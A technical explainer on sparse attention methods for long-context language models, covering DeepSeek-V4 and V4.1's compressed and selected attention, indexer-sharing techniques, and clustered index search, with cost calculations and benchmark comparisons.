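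*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) describes NAMOH, a method in which a trained router assigns each token to a few attention heads. Each head stores and reads only its own tokens, so the model doesn't rank earlier text. If each token goes to 8 of 32 heads, each head holds about a quarter of the text. The cache is then a quarter of the size that 32 heads with full attention would need, and each new token reads one sixteenth as much. The router's scores scale the heads' outputs, so the prediction error trains the router directly.

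The drawback is that the model assigns each token to heads before it has processed the later text that may need that token. A later token can read an earlier one only if they share a head. If the router assigned tokens at random, a token would be unable to read about 7 percent of earlier tokens in any one layer. Fu and colleagues report that NAMOH can outperform models of the same size that use all their heads, but they tested only models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 24 billion tokens.

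### Single tokens or blocks?

Selecting single tokens makes better use of a fixed limit on how many tokens a head can read. With a limit of 2,048, a head can read from 2,048 different places if it selects single tokens, but from only 32 if it selects blocks of 64. If an answer depends on 40 facts scattered through a long text, a head that selects blocks cannot read them all in one layer, however well it ranks the blocks.

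Blocks load faster than scattered tokens, but speed also depends on the graphics processor's matrix units, which work efficiently only on tiles of at least 16 rows. NSA fills such a tile with the 16 heads that share the same blocks. HiLS processes neighbouring queries together because they tend to select the same text. In texts of 64,000 tokens, 16 neighbouring queries with 32 blocks each needed about 102 different blocks, instead of up to 512. DSA's shared selection has a similar benefit.

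Block methods also have fewer candidates to score. In a text of 128,000 tokens, a selector with one summary per 64 tokens scores 2,000 candidates for each new token, while DSA's indexer scores 128,000. Many of the extra tokens in a block are useful anyway, because neighbouring tokens often have similar attention weights, as Yuan and colleagues saw in their full-attention model.

Small blocks are a compromise, but with them MoBA's original program was slower than full attention, because it stored a huge table of scores and spent most of its time sorting and merging. Xiao and colleagues wrote a version that avoids the table. With 128-token blocks and a 64,000-token text, its attention step took 49 milliseconds, compared with 99 for full attention.

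### Which results hold at large scale?

The advantage of smaller blocks is well supported in small models, since Lu and colleagues also found it at 1.5 billion parameters with texts of 32,000 tokens. Sparse attention can match full attention on short tests at every size up to NSA's 27 billion parameters, but such tests hardly test how well a model selects what to read. The short tests for a 1.4B HiLS model averaged fewer than 64 tokens, which fit easily inside its window.

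There is weaker evidence that sparse attention can do better than full attention on long texts. NSA's result comes from a single pair of models, and the largest gains for HiLS come from models with 345 million parameters. Hu and colleagues argue that selectors should be compared in small models, because a large model may compensate for a poor selection. That would explain why NSA found every needle at 64,000 tokens in DeepSeek's large model but only about half at 8,000 in Hu and colleagues' small one. The same effect could shrink the gains from HiLS in larger models.

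Some of these methods are in use. Moonshot reported in 2025 that it was using MoBA to serve Kimi's long-context requests, and InfLLM-V2 is part of MiniCPM4.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 use DSA. DeepSeek's newer models again combine compressed entries, selection and windows, as NSA did. But *LeanSparse* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as selecting compressed entries with a DSA-style indexer instead of NSA's selection method.

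## How do DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1 combine compression, selection and windows?

In NSA, every layer has a compressed branch, a selected branch and a window branch. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps a window of 128 tokens in every layer, but it divides the long-range work between two types of layer:

- **Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA)** merges every 4 tokens into one compressed entry. An indexer then selects which entries to read, as in DSA.
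- **Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA)** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

DeepSeek built two models this way. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. The first two of V4-Flash's 43 layers use only sliding windows. Of the other 41, 21 use CSA and 20 use HCA, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers use HCA, and the other 59 alternate between CSA and HCA.

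### How several tokens become one entry

HCA has the simpler form of compression. For each token j, the layer computes a vector c(j) of 512 numbers and a vector of scores z(j) of the same length. Number n of the compressed entry is then a weighted average over the 128 tokens in the block:

entry(n) = Σⱼ s(j,n) · c(j,n)

The model adds a learned adjustment to each score z(j,n) based on the token's place in the block, then applies a softmax over the block's scores to get the weights s(j,n). Each of the 512 numbers has its own set of weights, so one token can supply most of the first number and another token most of the second.

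CSA computes two such vectors for each token, one for the token's own block and one for the next block. The entry for tokens 5 to 8 combines the own-block vectors of tokens 5 to 8 with the next-block vectors of tokens 1 to 4, so it draws on eight tokens, although the model still stores only one entry for every four. Because of this overlap, a single entry can cover a whole phrase that crosses the border between two blocks.

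The compressed entries serve as both keys and values in the main attention, so the prediction error trains the compression weights directly. These learned weights can let an important token dominate an entry, whereas MoBA averages the keys in a block, which gives every token the same influence.

A CSA layer's indexer has its own compressed keys, made in the same way but with 128 numbers each, and scores them with the same formula as in DSA. V4-Flash then reads the 512 highest-scoring entries, which stand for 2,048 tokens, the same number of tokens that DeepSeek-V3.2 reads. V4-Pro reads 1,024 entries, which stand for 4,096 tokens. All heads share the selection.

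The layer attends to the compressed entries and the tokens in the window with a single softmax, whereas NSA computes its branches separately and sums their gated outputs. Each head in the layer also has a learned sink value, as in gpt-oss.

### Why compression needs a window

V4 lets a token read only the compressed entries of earlier blocks, because each entry contains information from every token in its block. If token 6 could read the entry for tokens 5 to 8, the model would see tokens 7 and 8 during training while learning to predict them, and it would learn to copy them.

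This rule also hides some earlier tokens. In an HCA layer, the second block covers tokens 129 to 256. Token 200 can read the entry for the first block but not the entry for its own, so without the window it would miss tokens 129 to 199. The first 128 tokens of a text would have no entries to read. The window fills this gap by storing the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. That is exactly long enough, because the last token of a block has 127 tokens before it in that block.

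CSA blocks are so short that a four-token window would be enough for this purpose. But *DeepSeek-V4* gives a second reason for the window: recent tokens are usually the most relevant, and the window keeps their full detail.

### A text of a million tokens

The table shows what one new token requires in each type of layer in V4-Pro when the text has 1,048,576 tokens.

| | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|
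| Tokens per compressed entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries for the whole text | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 262,144 | none |
| Compressed entries the layer reads | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Recent tokens it reads | 128 | 128 |

The CSA layer reads only 0.4 percent of its entries. The HCA layer reads eight times as many entries, even though it compresses the text much more. Both types read the same number of entries at 131,072 tokens, and the HCA layer reads fewer in shorter texts.

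In both CSA and HCA, the work per token grows with the length of the text, because HCA reads more entries and CSA's indexer scores more of them. Prefill work therefore still grows with the square of the length, but much more slowly than with full attention.

HCA may help where DSA is weakest, when a head spreads its attention thinly over many thousands of tokens. An HCA layer still attends to a summary of every block, while the CSA layers supply detail from a few places. It is plausible that the two kinds of layer complement each other in this way, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't test it.

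### What compression can lose

If DSA does not select a token for one query, later queries can still select it, but compression is permanent. Once the model has merged four tokens, later queries can attend to them individually only while they are still in the window.

For example, suppose a block has four tokens with the vectors (6, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 6), where the two numbers represent two properties. If the compression gives the first token 87 percent of the weight for the first number, and the last token 87 percent for the second, the compressed entry is (5.2, 5.2). A query for both properties, (1, 1), has dot products of 6, 0, 0 and 6 with the original tokens, but 10.4 with the entry. That is close to the 12 it would have with a token of (6, 6), so the entry scores almost as if the block contained a token with both properties, although it contains none.

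Real entries have much more room to keep tokens distinct. A CSA entry has 512 numbers for its block of four tokens, or 128 per token. An HCA entry has 4 per token, compared with 512 in DeepSeek-V3.2, not counting the small key for position. Raschka also considers HCA the greater compromise, since each of its entries summarises a much larger block.

The order of the text also affects what compression preserves, because the compression weights depend on the tokens in the block and on what came before them. If a question comes before a document, the vectors of the document's tokens can reflect the question, and the compressed entries can preserve what is relevant to it. If the question comes after the document, it can't affect how the document is compressed, so a name or number needed for the answer may have little influence on its entry.

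### How V4.1 shares caches and selections

The CSA layers account for most of V4's KV cache. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports cache sizes for 32 conversations of 64,000 tokens each, apparently in V4-Flash. The 21 CSA layers take up 14.1 GB, while the HCA entries and all the windows together take up about 0.5 GB.

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, reduces this by letting layers share. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 40 layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls the new design CSA2. Each layer still has its own queries and its own window, but its access to the rest of the text depends on its mode:

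- In **Full** mode, the layer makes its own entries and indexer keys, and its indexer selects 512 entries.
- In **Reindex** mode, the layer uses the entries and indexer keys of an earlier layer, but its own indexer makes a new selection.
- In **Reuse** mode, the layer uses both the entries and the selection of an earlier layer. It has no indexer work to do.

| Layers | Tokens per entry | Modes |
|---|---|---|
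| 1–2 | – | windows only |
| 3–20 | 2 | three groups of one Full and five Reuse layers |
| 21–24 | 1 | one Full and three Reuse layers |
| 25–40 | 1 | four groups of one Reindex and three Reuse layers |

In V4.1-Flash, only four layers make entries for the long-range cache. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. V4-Flash stores about 5.4 because each of its 41 long-range layers makes its own entries. Each entry in V4.1-Flash also takes about half the memory, so its long-range cache is roughly a quarter the size of V4-Flash's.

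V4.1 merges fewer tokens than V4, and its last 20 layers merge none. Its entries can't overlap. It also has no HCA layers, so no layer reads a summary of the whole text, and a layer misses anything outside its window that isn't selected. In a text of 131,072 tokens, layers 21 to 40 read 512 entries, or 0.4 percent of the text, compared with 1.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

V4.1 also makes only eight separate selections for 38 layers. Neighbouring layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 often select different tokens, so forcing them to share every selection after training could hurt the model. V4.1 was trained with shared selections from the start, so its layers could adapt. The layers in a group can also weight the same 512 entries differently, since each layer has its own queries.

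### A candidate pool for later indexers

An indexer normally scores every entry in the text, which takes a lot of computation if each token has its own entry. V4.1 avoids repeating this in the Reindex layers. For each new token, layer 21 scores all the entries and selects 512 for its own use. It also groups the entries into blocks of 8, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring entry, and keeps the best 2,048 blocks. These blocks form a candidate pool of up to 16,384 entries. Each of the four Reindex layers scores only this pool and selects its own 512 entries from it.

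For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, layer 21 scores 1,048,576 entries and each Reindex layer scores 16,384. The total is about 1.1 million scores, compared with 5.2 million if all five indexers scored the whole text.

Using the highest score in each block avoids the problem with MoBA's averages. But only layer 21's scores determine the pool, so if a block is left out, none of the Reindex layers can select a token from it, however well the token matches their own queries. The pool is 32 times as large as a selection, which leaves some room for differences between the layers' queries. DeepSeek introduced the pool during post-training and applied the same restriction then as at inference, so the later indexers could learn to work within it.

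### The encoder and the decoder

V4.1 uses its first 20 layers as an encoder and its last 20 as a decoder. The encoder is causal, so each token attends only to earlier tokens, whereas encoders in older translation models let tokens attend to the whole sentence in both directions.

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer makes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so to fill the cache for layer 35, a server must run every prompt token through the first 34 layers. In V4.1, the decoder's long-range cache entries all come from the encoder's output. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the rest of the decoder, and the model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token but 16 billion for each token it generates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits the idea to an earlier design called YOCO.

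The decoder's windows are an exception, because each layer still makes its own keys and values for recent tokens. Each layer's window depends on the one below it, so reconstructing all 20 windows exactly would require running the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 prompt tokens through the decoder. DeepSeek runs only the last 128. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, runs all prompt tokens through the encoder and the first decoder layer, and at most the last 128 through the other 19 (LMSYS, 2026).

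The resulting windows are approximate. DeepSeek justifies this with the finding that information carried through stacked windows fades long before it reaches the theoretical limit. It also simulated the approximation during post-training so the model could adapt to it.

The split could also affect reasoning about long texts. In an ordinary model, later layers can read versions of distant tokens that many layers have refined. V4.1's decoder layers all read the version that the encoder produced. If linking two distant facts takes more than 20 layers of processing, the result can reach later tokens only through the windows or text that the model writes. DeepSeek reports no test of this effect.

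### From full attention to sparse training

DeepSeek has introduced sparse attention earlier in training with each generation.

| Model | Before sparse attention | With sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | a finished full-attention base model | about 0.9 trillion tokens of continued training |
| V4-Flash | 1 trillion tokens | about 31 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | none | 45 trillion |

DeepSeek first trained V4-Flash with dense attention on texts of 4,000 tokens. It switched on selection when it extended the texts to 64,000 tokens, after a short stage that trained the indexer, and later extended them to a million. It trained V4-Pro the same way on 33 trillion tokens, but with a longer dense stage, whose length *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give.

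DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first step, starting with texts of 64,000 tokens and extending them to a million tokens after 34 trillion tokens of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't explain how the new model could skip the short stage that prepared the indexers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. The window probably helps, because it gives every layer useful text to attend to while the indexers are still learning. Ahmad and Yun also skipped such a stage for their selectors, but their models were already trained.

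Training from scratch avoids abruptly changing the attention mechanism of a finished model. But it leaves V4 and V4.1 without a full-attention counterpart for comparison, like the one DeepSeek-V3.2 has, because producing one would require a second training run of more than 30 trillion tokens.

### What the base models scored

DeepSeek tested the base models, before post-training, under the same conditions. The table shows some of the results. SimpleQA Verified has short factual questions, BigCodeBench and HumanEval test programming, MGSM tests school mathematics in several languages, and LongBench-V2 has questions about long documents.

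| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, billions | 671 | 284 | 1,600 | 552 |
| Parameters used per token, billions | 37 | 13 | 49 | 8 or 16 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| HellaSwag | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
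| MATH (contest problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| LongBench-V2 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests, with fewer than half the parameters. It scored lower on the other seven, most clearly on BigCodeBench (by 7.1 points) and MATH (by 3.1). V4-Pro made up the deficit on MATH but not on BigCodeBench, although it is more than twice the size of V3.2.

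The scores don't show whether the new attention caused the gain on LongBench-V2 or the loss on BigCodeBench, because other things changed too. V4 had new training data, with more long documents and examples of agents at work. DeepSeek also switched most of the training to a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and replaced the usual residual connections with several parallel streams that the model mixes between layers. The models also differ in size. V4.1 added images to the training data and another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Raschka likewise interprets V4's savings as results of the whole design.

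Short tests are even less informative about selection. V4-Flash's CSA layers read up to 512 entries, which is every entry in a prompt of up to 2,048 tokens, so selection can't lower a score on a prompt that short. Compression could lower it, but so could any of the other changes.

On LongBench-V2, the only long-text test in the table, V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash by 0.5 points, compared with 5.8 on MMLU-Pro and 12.2 on SimpleQA Verified. The larger size and newer data may have added knowledge while the new attention helped little on long texts, but the evidence is weak because there is only one long-text test and the models differ in so many ways.

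Scores for finished models are harder still to interpret. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek improved V4-Flash largely through a new round of fine-tuning, without changing its architecture or number of parameters. The amount of reasoning can also affect scores more than the attention design does. On MRCR, a retrieval test with texts of up to a million tokens, V4-Flash scored 37.5 when it answered directly and 76.9 when it reasoned first. V4's retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declines, but without a full-attention version to compare it with, there is no way to tell how much of the decline comes from compression or selection.

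V4.1-Flash's base model is 6.3 points behind V4-Pro on LongBench-V2, but after post-training it solved 74.2 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 62.7 percent for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to better data and training environments. DeepSeek (2026) was confident enough in the smaller model to send V4-Pro's users to it from September 14 until a larger V4.1 model is ready.

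### Missing tests and stated limits

An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model, train it again and measure the difference, would be stronger evidence than these comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* contains no ablation of the model's attention. It doesn't compare CSA with DSA, test the model without HCA layers, or vary the compression rates. DeepSeek acknowledges that it kept many components from preliminary tests to reduce risk, which made the architecture relatively complex. It plans to find out which components are essential.

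*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mentions several relevant tests but gives no scores for them. It says that the encoder-decoder split performs comparably to a baseline and that the approximate windows have a negligible effect. It doesn't report how quality changed when DeepSeek removed HCA or shared selections between layers.

DeepSeek reports no systematic loss of ability in its own tests, but warns that selection errors and approximate windows could still cause failures in untested cases. It plans further stress tests, particularly of retrieval from long texts.

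## How much computation, memory and money does sparse attention save?

Sparse attention can save arithmetic, memory traffic and storage, but a method may save one without the others. The table compares three kinds of attention in a single layer with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.2. It lists the resources each kind uses to process one new token after a text of 131,072 tokens. The window is 2,048 tokens long, so the main attention reads the same number of tokens in the last two columns.

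| | Full attention | DSA | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 18.3 billion | 1.36 billion | 0.29 billion |
| Cache read | 151 MB | 19 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Cache stored | 151 MB | 168 MB | 2.4 MB |

The sliding window cuts arithmetic, memory traffic and storage 64-fold, although a real hybrid model saves much less because some of its layers still use full attention. DSA cuts arithmetic 13-fold and memory traffic 8-fold, but its indexer keys add 11 percent to the storage that full attention needs.

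### Working out the cost of DSA

In decode, each of the 128 heads compares its query with 576 numbers per token it reads, then averages 512 numbers. That takes 128 × (576 + 512) = 139,264 multiplications per token. The indexer has 64 heads with 128 numbers each, so it needs only 64 × 128 = 8,192 multiplications to score a token. For a text of 131,072 tokens:

- Full attention needs 131,072 × 139,264 = 18.3 billion multiplications.
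- DSA's indexer needs 131,072 × 8,192 = 1.07 billion.
- DSA's main attention needs 2,048 × 139,264 = 0.29 billion.

The main attention does 64 times less work, but the indexer still scores the whole text. Beyond about 35,000 tokens, this scoring takes more arithmetic than the main attention. The total saving cannot exceed 17-fold (139,264 / 8,192), however long the text gets.

This count weights all multiplications equally, but the indexer uses 8-bit numbers, which take less computation to multiply. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. With that weighting, DSA reduces the count 22-fold at 131,072 tokens and at most 34-fold.

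The saving is much smaller in prefill, because full attention can run in multi-head mode there, which takes less arithmetic. Each of the 128 heads works with a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128, so each pair of tokens takes 128 × (192 + 128) = 40,960 multiplications, less than a third of the number needed in decode. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, DSA reduces the arithmetic only 3.3-fold, and the saving does not exceed 5-fold at any prompt length.

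On prompts shorter than about 16,000 tokens, DSA in multi-query mode would do more arithmetic than full attention, which is probably why DeepSeek runs short prompts in multi-head mode and masks the tokens that the indexer did not select. The masked version does all the arithmetic of full attention plus the indexer's scoring, but it needs less arithmetic per pair of tokens than multi-query mode.

### What developers have measured

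*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a significant speed-up over the model's full-attention predecessor on long texts. DeepSeek benchmarked its own service on Nvidia H800 chips, converted the results to dollars at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and plotted the cost of a token against its position in the text. The company also cut its API prices by more than half when it released the experimental version in September 2025, but this is weaker evidence because prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

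For a single user, DSA keeps generation speed nearly constant as the context grows. When Dilbaz and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight H200 chips, it generated 89.1 tokens per second at 10,000 tokens of context and 85.5 at 128,000. GLM-5 slowed from 68.5 tokens per second at 10,000 to 65.0 at 195,000.

A provider with many users still pays heavily for long texts, because DSA doesn't reduce storage. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a DSA model with 30 billion parameters. Each H100 chip had room for about 800,000 tokens of cache, enough for 80 conversations of 10,000 tokens or 4 of 200,000. With the cache full, the chip generated 2,700 tokens per second in total for the short conversations and 197 for the long ones. If the chip costs $2 per hour, that is $0.21 and $2.82 per million tokens. The long conversations cost more per token because so few fit on the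 chip, even though each ran faster than a short one (49 tokens per second against 34).

DeepSeek's later models reduce storage as well. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per new token and 10 percent of its cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent and 7 percent. The baseline is somewhat artificial, since DeepSeek trained V3.2 on texts of at most 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, V3.2's 61 indexers would need 524 billion multiplications for each new token, about 14 times as many as the 37 billion parameters that the model uses. Most of the computation saved is therefore indexer work that V3.2 never does in practice. V4's cache is about 2 percent as large as that of a common form of grouped-query attention, with 8 key-value heads of 128 entries, and this comparison gives a better idea of the storage saved.

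V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for its long-range cache, so a text of 1,048,576 tokens takes up 0.93 GB. Llama-3-70B needs 368 times as much. V4.1-Flash's computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, mainly because so few of its indexers scan the whole text. V4.1-Flash needs about 10,000 4-bit multiplications to score one earlier token across all its layers, compared with about 500,000 multiplications for V3.2.

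### Sharing the indexer's work

In models that select tokens with an indexer, selection is now often the slowest part of attention. Dilbaz and colleagues found that scoring tokens took two thirds of the attention time in a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 when the model generated text at a context length of 128,000 tokens. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ADIndex* that the indexer can take 54 percent of all processing time during prefill at that length.

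IndexCache reduces this work by removing most of the indexers. Layers without an indexer reuse an earlier layer's selection, as in V4.1's Reuse mode. With a quarter of the indexers left, Bai and colleagues' 30B model processed a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5 and generated 86 tokens per second for a single user instead of 58.

The effect on quality depends on which indexers remain. Spacing them evenly is simple, but it can remove the indexer from a layer that depends strongly on its own selection. Bai and colleagues therefore started with all indexers and removed them one at a time. At each step, they tested the removal of every remaining candidate on a fixed sample of texts, then removed the one whose absence worsened the model's predictions least. They also tested a version with further training, in which each remaining indexer learned to imitate the average attention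 of all the layers that use its selection. The table shows the average score on five long-text benchmarks.

| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced | Chosen by search | Evenly spaced, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| One half | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| One quarter | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| One eighth | 35.3 | 46.1 | not tested |

With a quarter of the indexers, either the search or the training recovers nearly all of the loss. With an eighth, the model still scores 4 points below the original after the search. The loss is mostly on long texts. On four benchmarks of reasoning, coding and instruction following, the average stayed within a point of the original in every version except the one with an eighth of the indexers evenly spaced.

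The results were similar for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. Its average score on long-text tests fell from 78.4 to 72.7 when it kept a quarter of its indexers at evenly spaced layers, but only to 78.0 when a search chose which quarter to keep. This is somewhat surprising, because neighbouring layers of GLM-5 share only about 40 percent of their selected tokens. The tokens that only one of two layers selects probably receive little attention in either. Z.ai has since designed GLM-5.2 so that every four layers share one indexer.

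Dilbaz and colleagues' Multi-layer Indexer keeps the indexers but stops the main attention from waiting for them. Each layer reads the tokens that the previous layer's indexer selected, while its own indexer selects tokens for the next layer. The chip does as much arithmetic as before, but does much of it in parallel. With this change, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated text 20 to 26 percent faster for a single user, with no further training. Its RULER score fell by 2 percent and GLM-5's rose by 2 percent, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

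Combining the two methods, with a quarter of the indexers and parallel scoring, made DeepSeek-V3.2 32 percent faster at 128,000 tokens. Reducing indexing time further would help a single user little, since keeping only two of the model's 61 indexers, without parallel scoring, made it only 31 percent faster. Other parts of the model take up the rest of the time.

Sharing indexers too widely can also hurt accuracy. With only one sixteenth of its indexers left, GLM-5 lost 61 percent of its RULER score and found none of the hidden needles. Dilbaz and colleagues then retrained only the remaining indexers, about 0.5 percent of the parameters. The model found every needle again, and the loss on RULER shrank to 7 percent.

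ADIndex shares work between neighbouring tokens instead of between layers. A small extra indexer scans the text once for a group of 4 to 16 tokens and makes a shortlist. The original indexer then scores only the shortlist for each token. This works because the indexer selects much of the same text for neighbouring tokens. In tests, the selections for 16 tokens covered at most 4,486 to 22,688 different tokens, depending on the layer, compared with 32,768 if each token's 2,048 selections had not overlapped with the others. Qi and colleagues report a 1.54-fold speed-up of the whole service at 128,000 tokens, with almost no loss of quality. The method suits prefill, where many tokens are available at once. In decode, it helps only when the model checks several guessed tokens in one step.

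### Searching an index instead of scoring every token

Sharing divides the indexer's work by a fixed number, but the work for each new token still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Databases avoid a similar problem by organising their contents in advance. A model can do the same by grouping the indexer keys, scoring one representative per group, and then scoring only the keys in the highest-scoring groups.

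An existing method, HISA, groups neighbouring keys and represents each group by its average, which has the same weakness as MoBA's averages. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) tested HISA in GLM-5.3 with room for 8,192 candidates. HISA found 84 percent of the tokens that a full scan would select in a 16,000-token context, but only 42 percent in a 256,000-token context, because the longer context has more groups while the number of candidates stays the same.

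AttentionIndex groups keys by similarity instead, so that keys relevant to the same query tend to be together:

1. New keys stay in an open window, where later tokens can find them immediately.
2. After every 1,024 keys, the software sorts the window into eight clusters of about 128 similar keys.
3. After every 16,384 keys, it regroups the whole text, starting from the previous clusters to save work.
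4. Each new token scores the clusters' representatives, collects candidates from the best clusters, and selects 2,048 tokens from among them with the ordinary index score.

To preserve causal order, each token uses a version of the index built only from earlier keys. Otherwise, a later key could influence a cluster's representative and so affect what an earlier token selects.

At 1,048,576 tokens, there are about 8,192 clusters. Each new token needs about 32,768 scores, one for each cluster and each of 24,576 candidates, which is 32 times fewer than a full scan. The whole prefill speeds up far less. Park and Hwu measured 1.6 to 1.8 times the original speed for GLM-5.3 and 1.3 to 1.6 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Selection had taken 58 and 53 percent of the prefill time in these models, so removing it entirely would make prefill only 2.4 and 2.1 times as fast. Building and maintaining the index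 also takes time.

The table shows the effect on accuracy with 24,576 candidates. The RULER texts were 128,000 to 512,000 tokens long. InfiniteBench is another set of long-text tasks.

| Model and test | Full scan | HISA | AttentionIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, RULER | 81.8 | 62.6 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.3, InfiniteBench | 83.0 | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| GLM-5.3, LongBench-V2 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| V4-Flash, RULER | 77.8 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
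| V4-Flash, InfiniteBench | 81.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| V4-Flash, LongBench-V2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Grouping by similarity clearly works better than grouping by position on RULER. It may still score a few points lower than a full scan, but with only 198 RULER prompts, part of that gap could be due to chance. The three methods score similarly on LongBench-V2, so that benchmark is a weak test of how well a method finds the right tokens.

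Clusters of similar keys are hard to load efficiently because their members are scattered through memory. *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Meituan that addresses this. It sorts the keys in each stretch of text into groups of eight similar keys, then copies eight complete groups into a page of 64 keys, which the chip can load as a single run of data. A page's score is the highest score of any of its groups, so one high-scoring group is enough for the page to be selected. At about a million tokens, selection is 4.7 times as fast as in DSA, and selection and attention together are 35.6 times as fast as full attention.

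### Latent Sparse Attention and texts of ten million tokens

The case for an index grows stronger as the context gets longer. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) timed a layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, whose indexer scores one entry for every four tokens. At 10 million tokens, the indexer took 98 percent of the layer's prefill time.

Latent Sparse Attention projects the model's own keys and queries into a smaller, 64-dimensional space and clusters the keys there. The researchers trained only these projections, on 352 million tokens, to imitate the frozen model's attention. The method combines every four neighbouring keys, then sorts each stretch of 512 tokens into buckets that hold eight tokens on average. For each query, it scores the buckets and attends to the tokens in the highest-scoring ones, usually 4,096 tokens in all, plus four sink tokens and the latest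 512. Unlike AttentionIndex, it doesn't score the tokens within a bucket separately.

In the flat version, each query scores every bucket, so the work per query still grows in proportion to the length of the text. The tree version searches a hierarchy of buckets from the top down, much as Recursive Sparse Attention does, so the work per query grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The table shows the flat version's speed-ups at 10 million tokens. The original Qwen-3.8-27B uses full attention in these layers, while GLM-5.3-Flash has its own sparse attention.

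| | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen-3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer, prefill | 22.7 | 72.4 |
| Whole model, time to first token | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| One attention layer, decode | 4.6 | 42.5 |
| Whole model, time per token | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The whole model speeds up much less than a single layer does because its other layers and components run no faster. For Qwen, the wait for the first token still drops from 76 minutes to about 8. At a million tokens, the same setup made GLM-5.3-Flash only 6 to 9 percent faster. Splitting GLM-5.3-Flash across chips differently raised its first-token speedup at 10 million tokens from 2.2 times to 5.8 times.

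On long-text tests of up to a million tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash scored within 3 points of its score with its original attention. It fell up to 8 points behind between 2 and 5 million tokens, and was within 4 points on RULER at 10 million. Qwen stayed within 5 points of its full-attention score up to a million tokens. At 10 million, it scored 63.9 on RULER against 59.9 with full attention, which itself works poorly at that length. The tree version lost more accuracy. With it, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8 on RULER at 10 million tokens, compared with 66.8 for the flat version. The tree version is also not yet faster in prefill at that length, so its advantage is mostly extrapolated to longer texts.

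Kubicek and colleagues also trained small models of about 0.5 billion parameters from scratch with a version that clusters the attention's own keys. After training on texts of 128,000 tokens, this version had the same loss as full attention (1.085), compared with 1.117 for NSA and 1.154 for a sliding window. It scored 32.2 on RULER at that length, compared with 34.7 for full attention and 19.2 for NSA. The long-text stage of training finished 1.24 times as fast as with full attention. None of these versions shrinks the KV cache, which in GLM-5.3-Flash takes 10 GiB per attention layer at 10 million tokens.

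### Short texts, scattered data and busy servers

All these methods add work, and their savings exceed it only above a certain text length. In decode, DSA starts to save arithmetic at about 2,200 tokens, but a search index needs far longer texts. AttentionIndex matched or beat a full scan at every candidate limit only from 384,000 tokens on GLM-5.3 and from 512,000 on V4-Flash. At 512,000 tokens, Qwen generated text about 13 percent more slowly with Latent Sparse Attention than with full attention. In Meituan's released model, pairs of layers always share one selection, but the model searches groups of keys only from the length where that becomes faster, according to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

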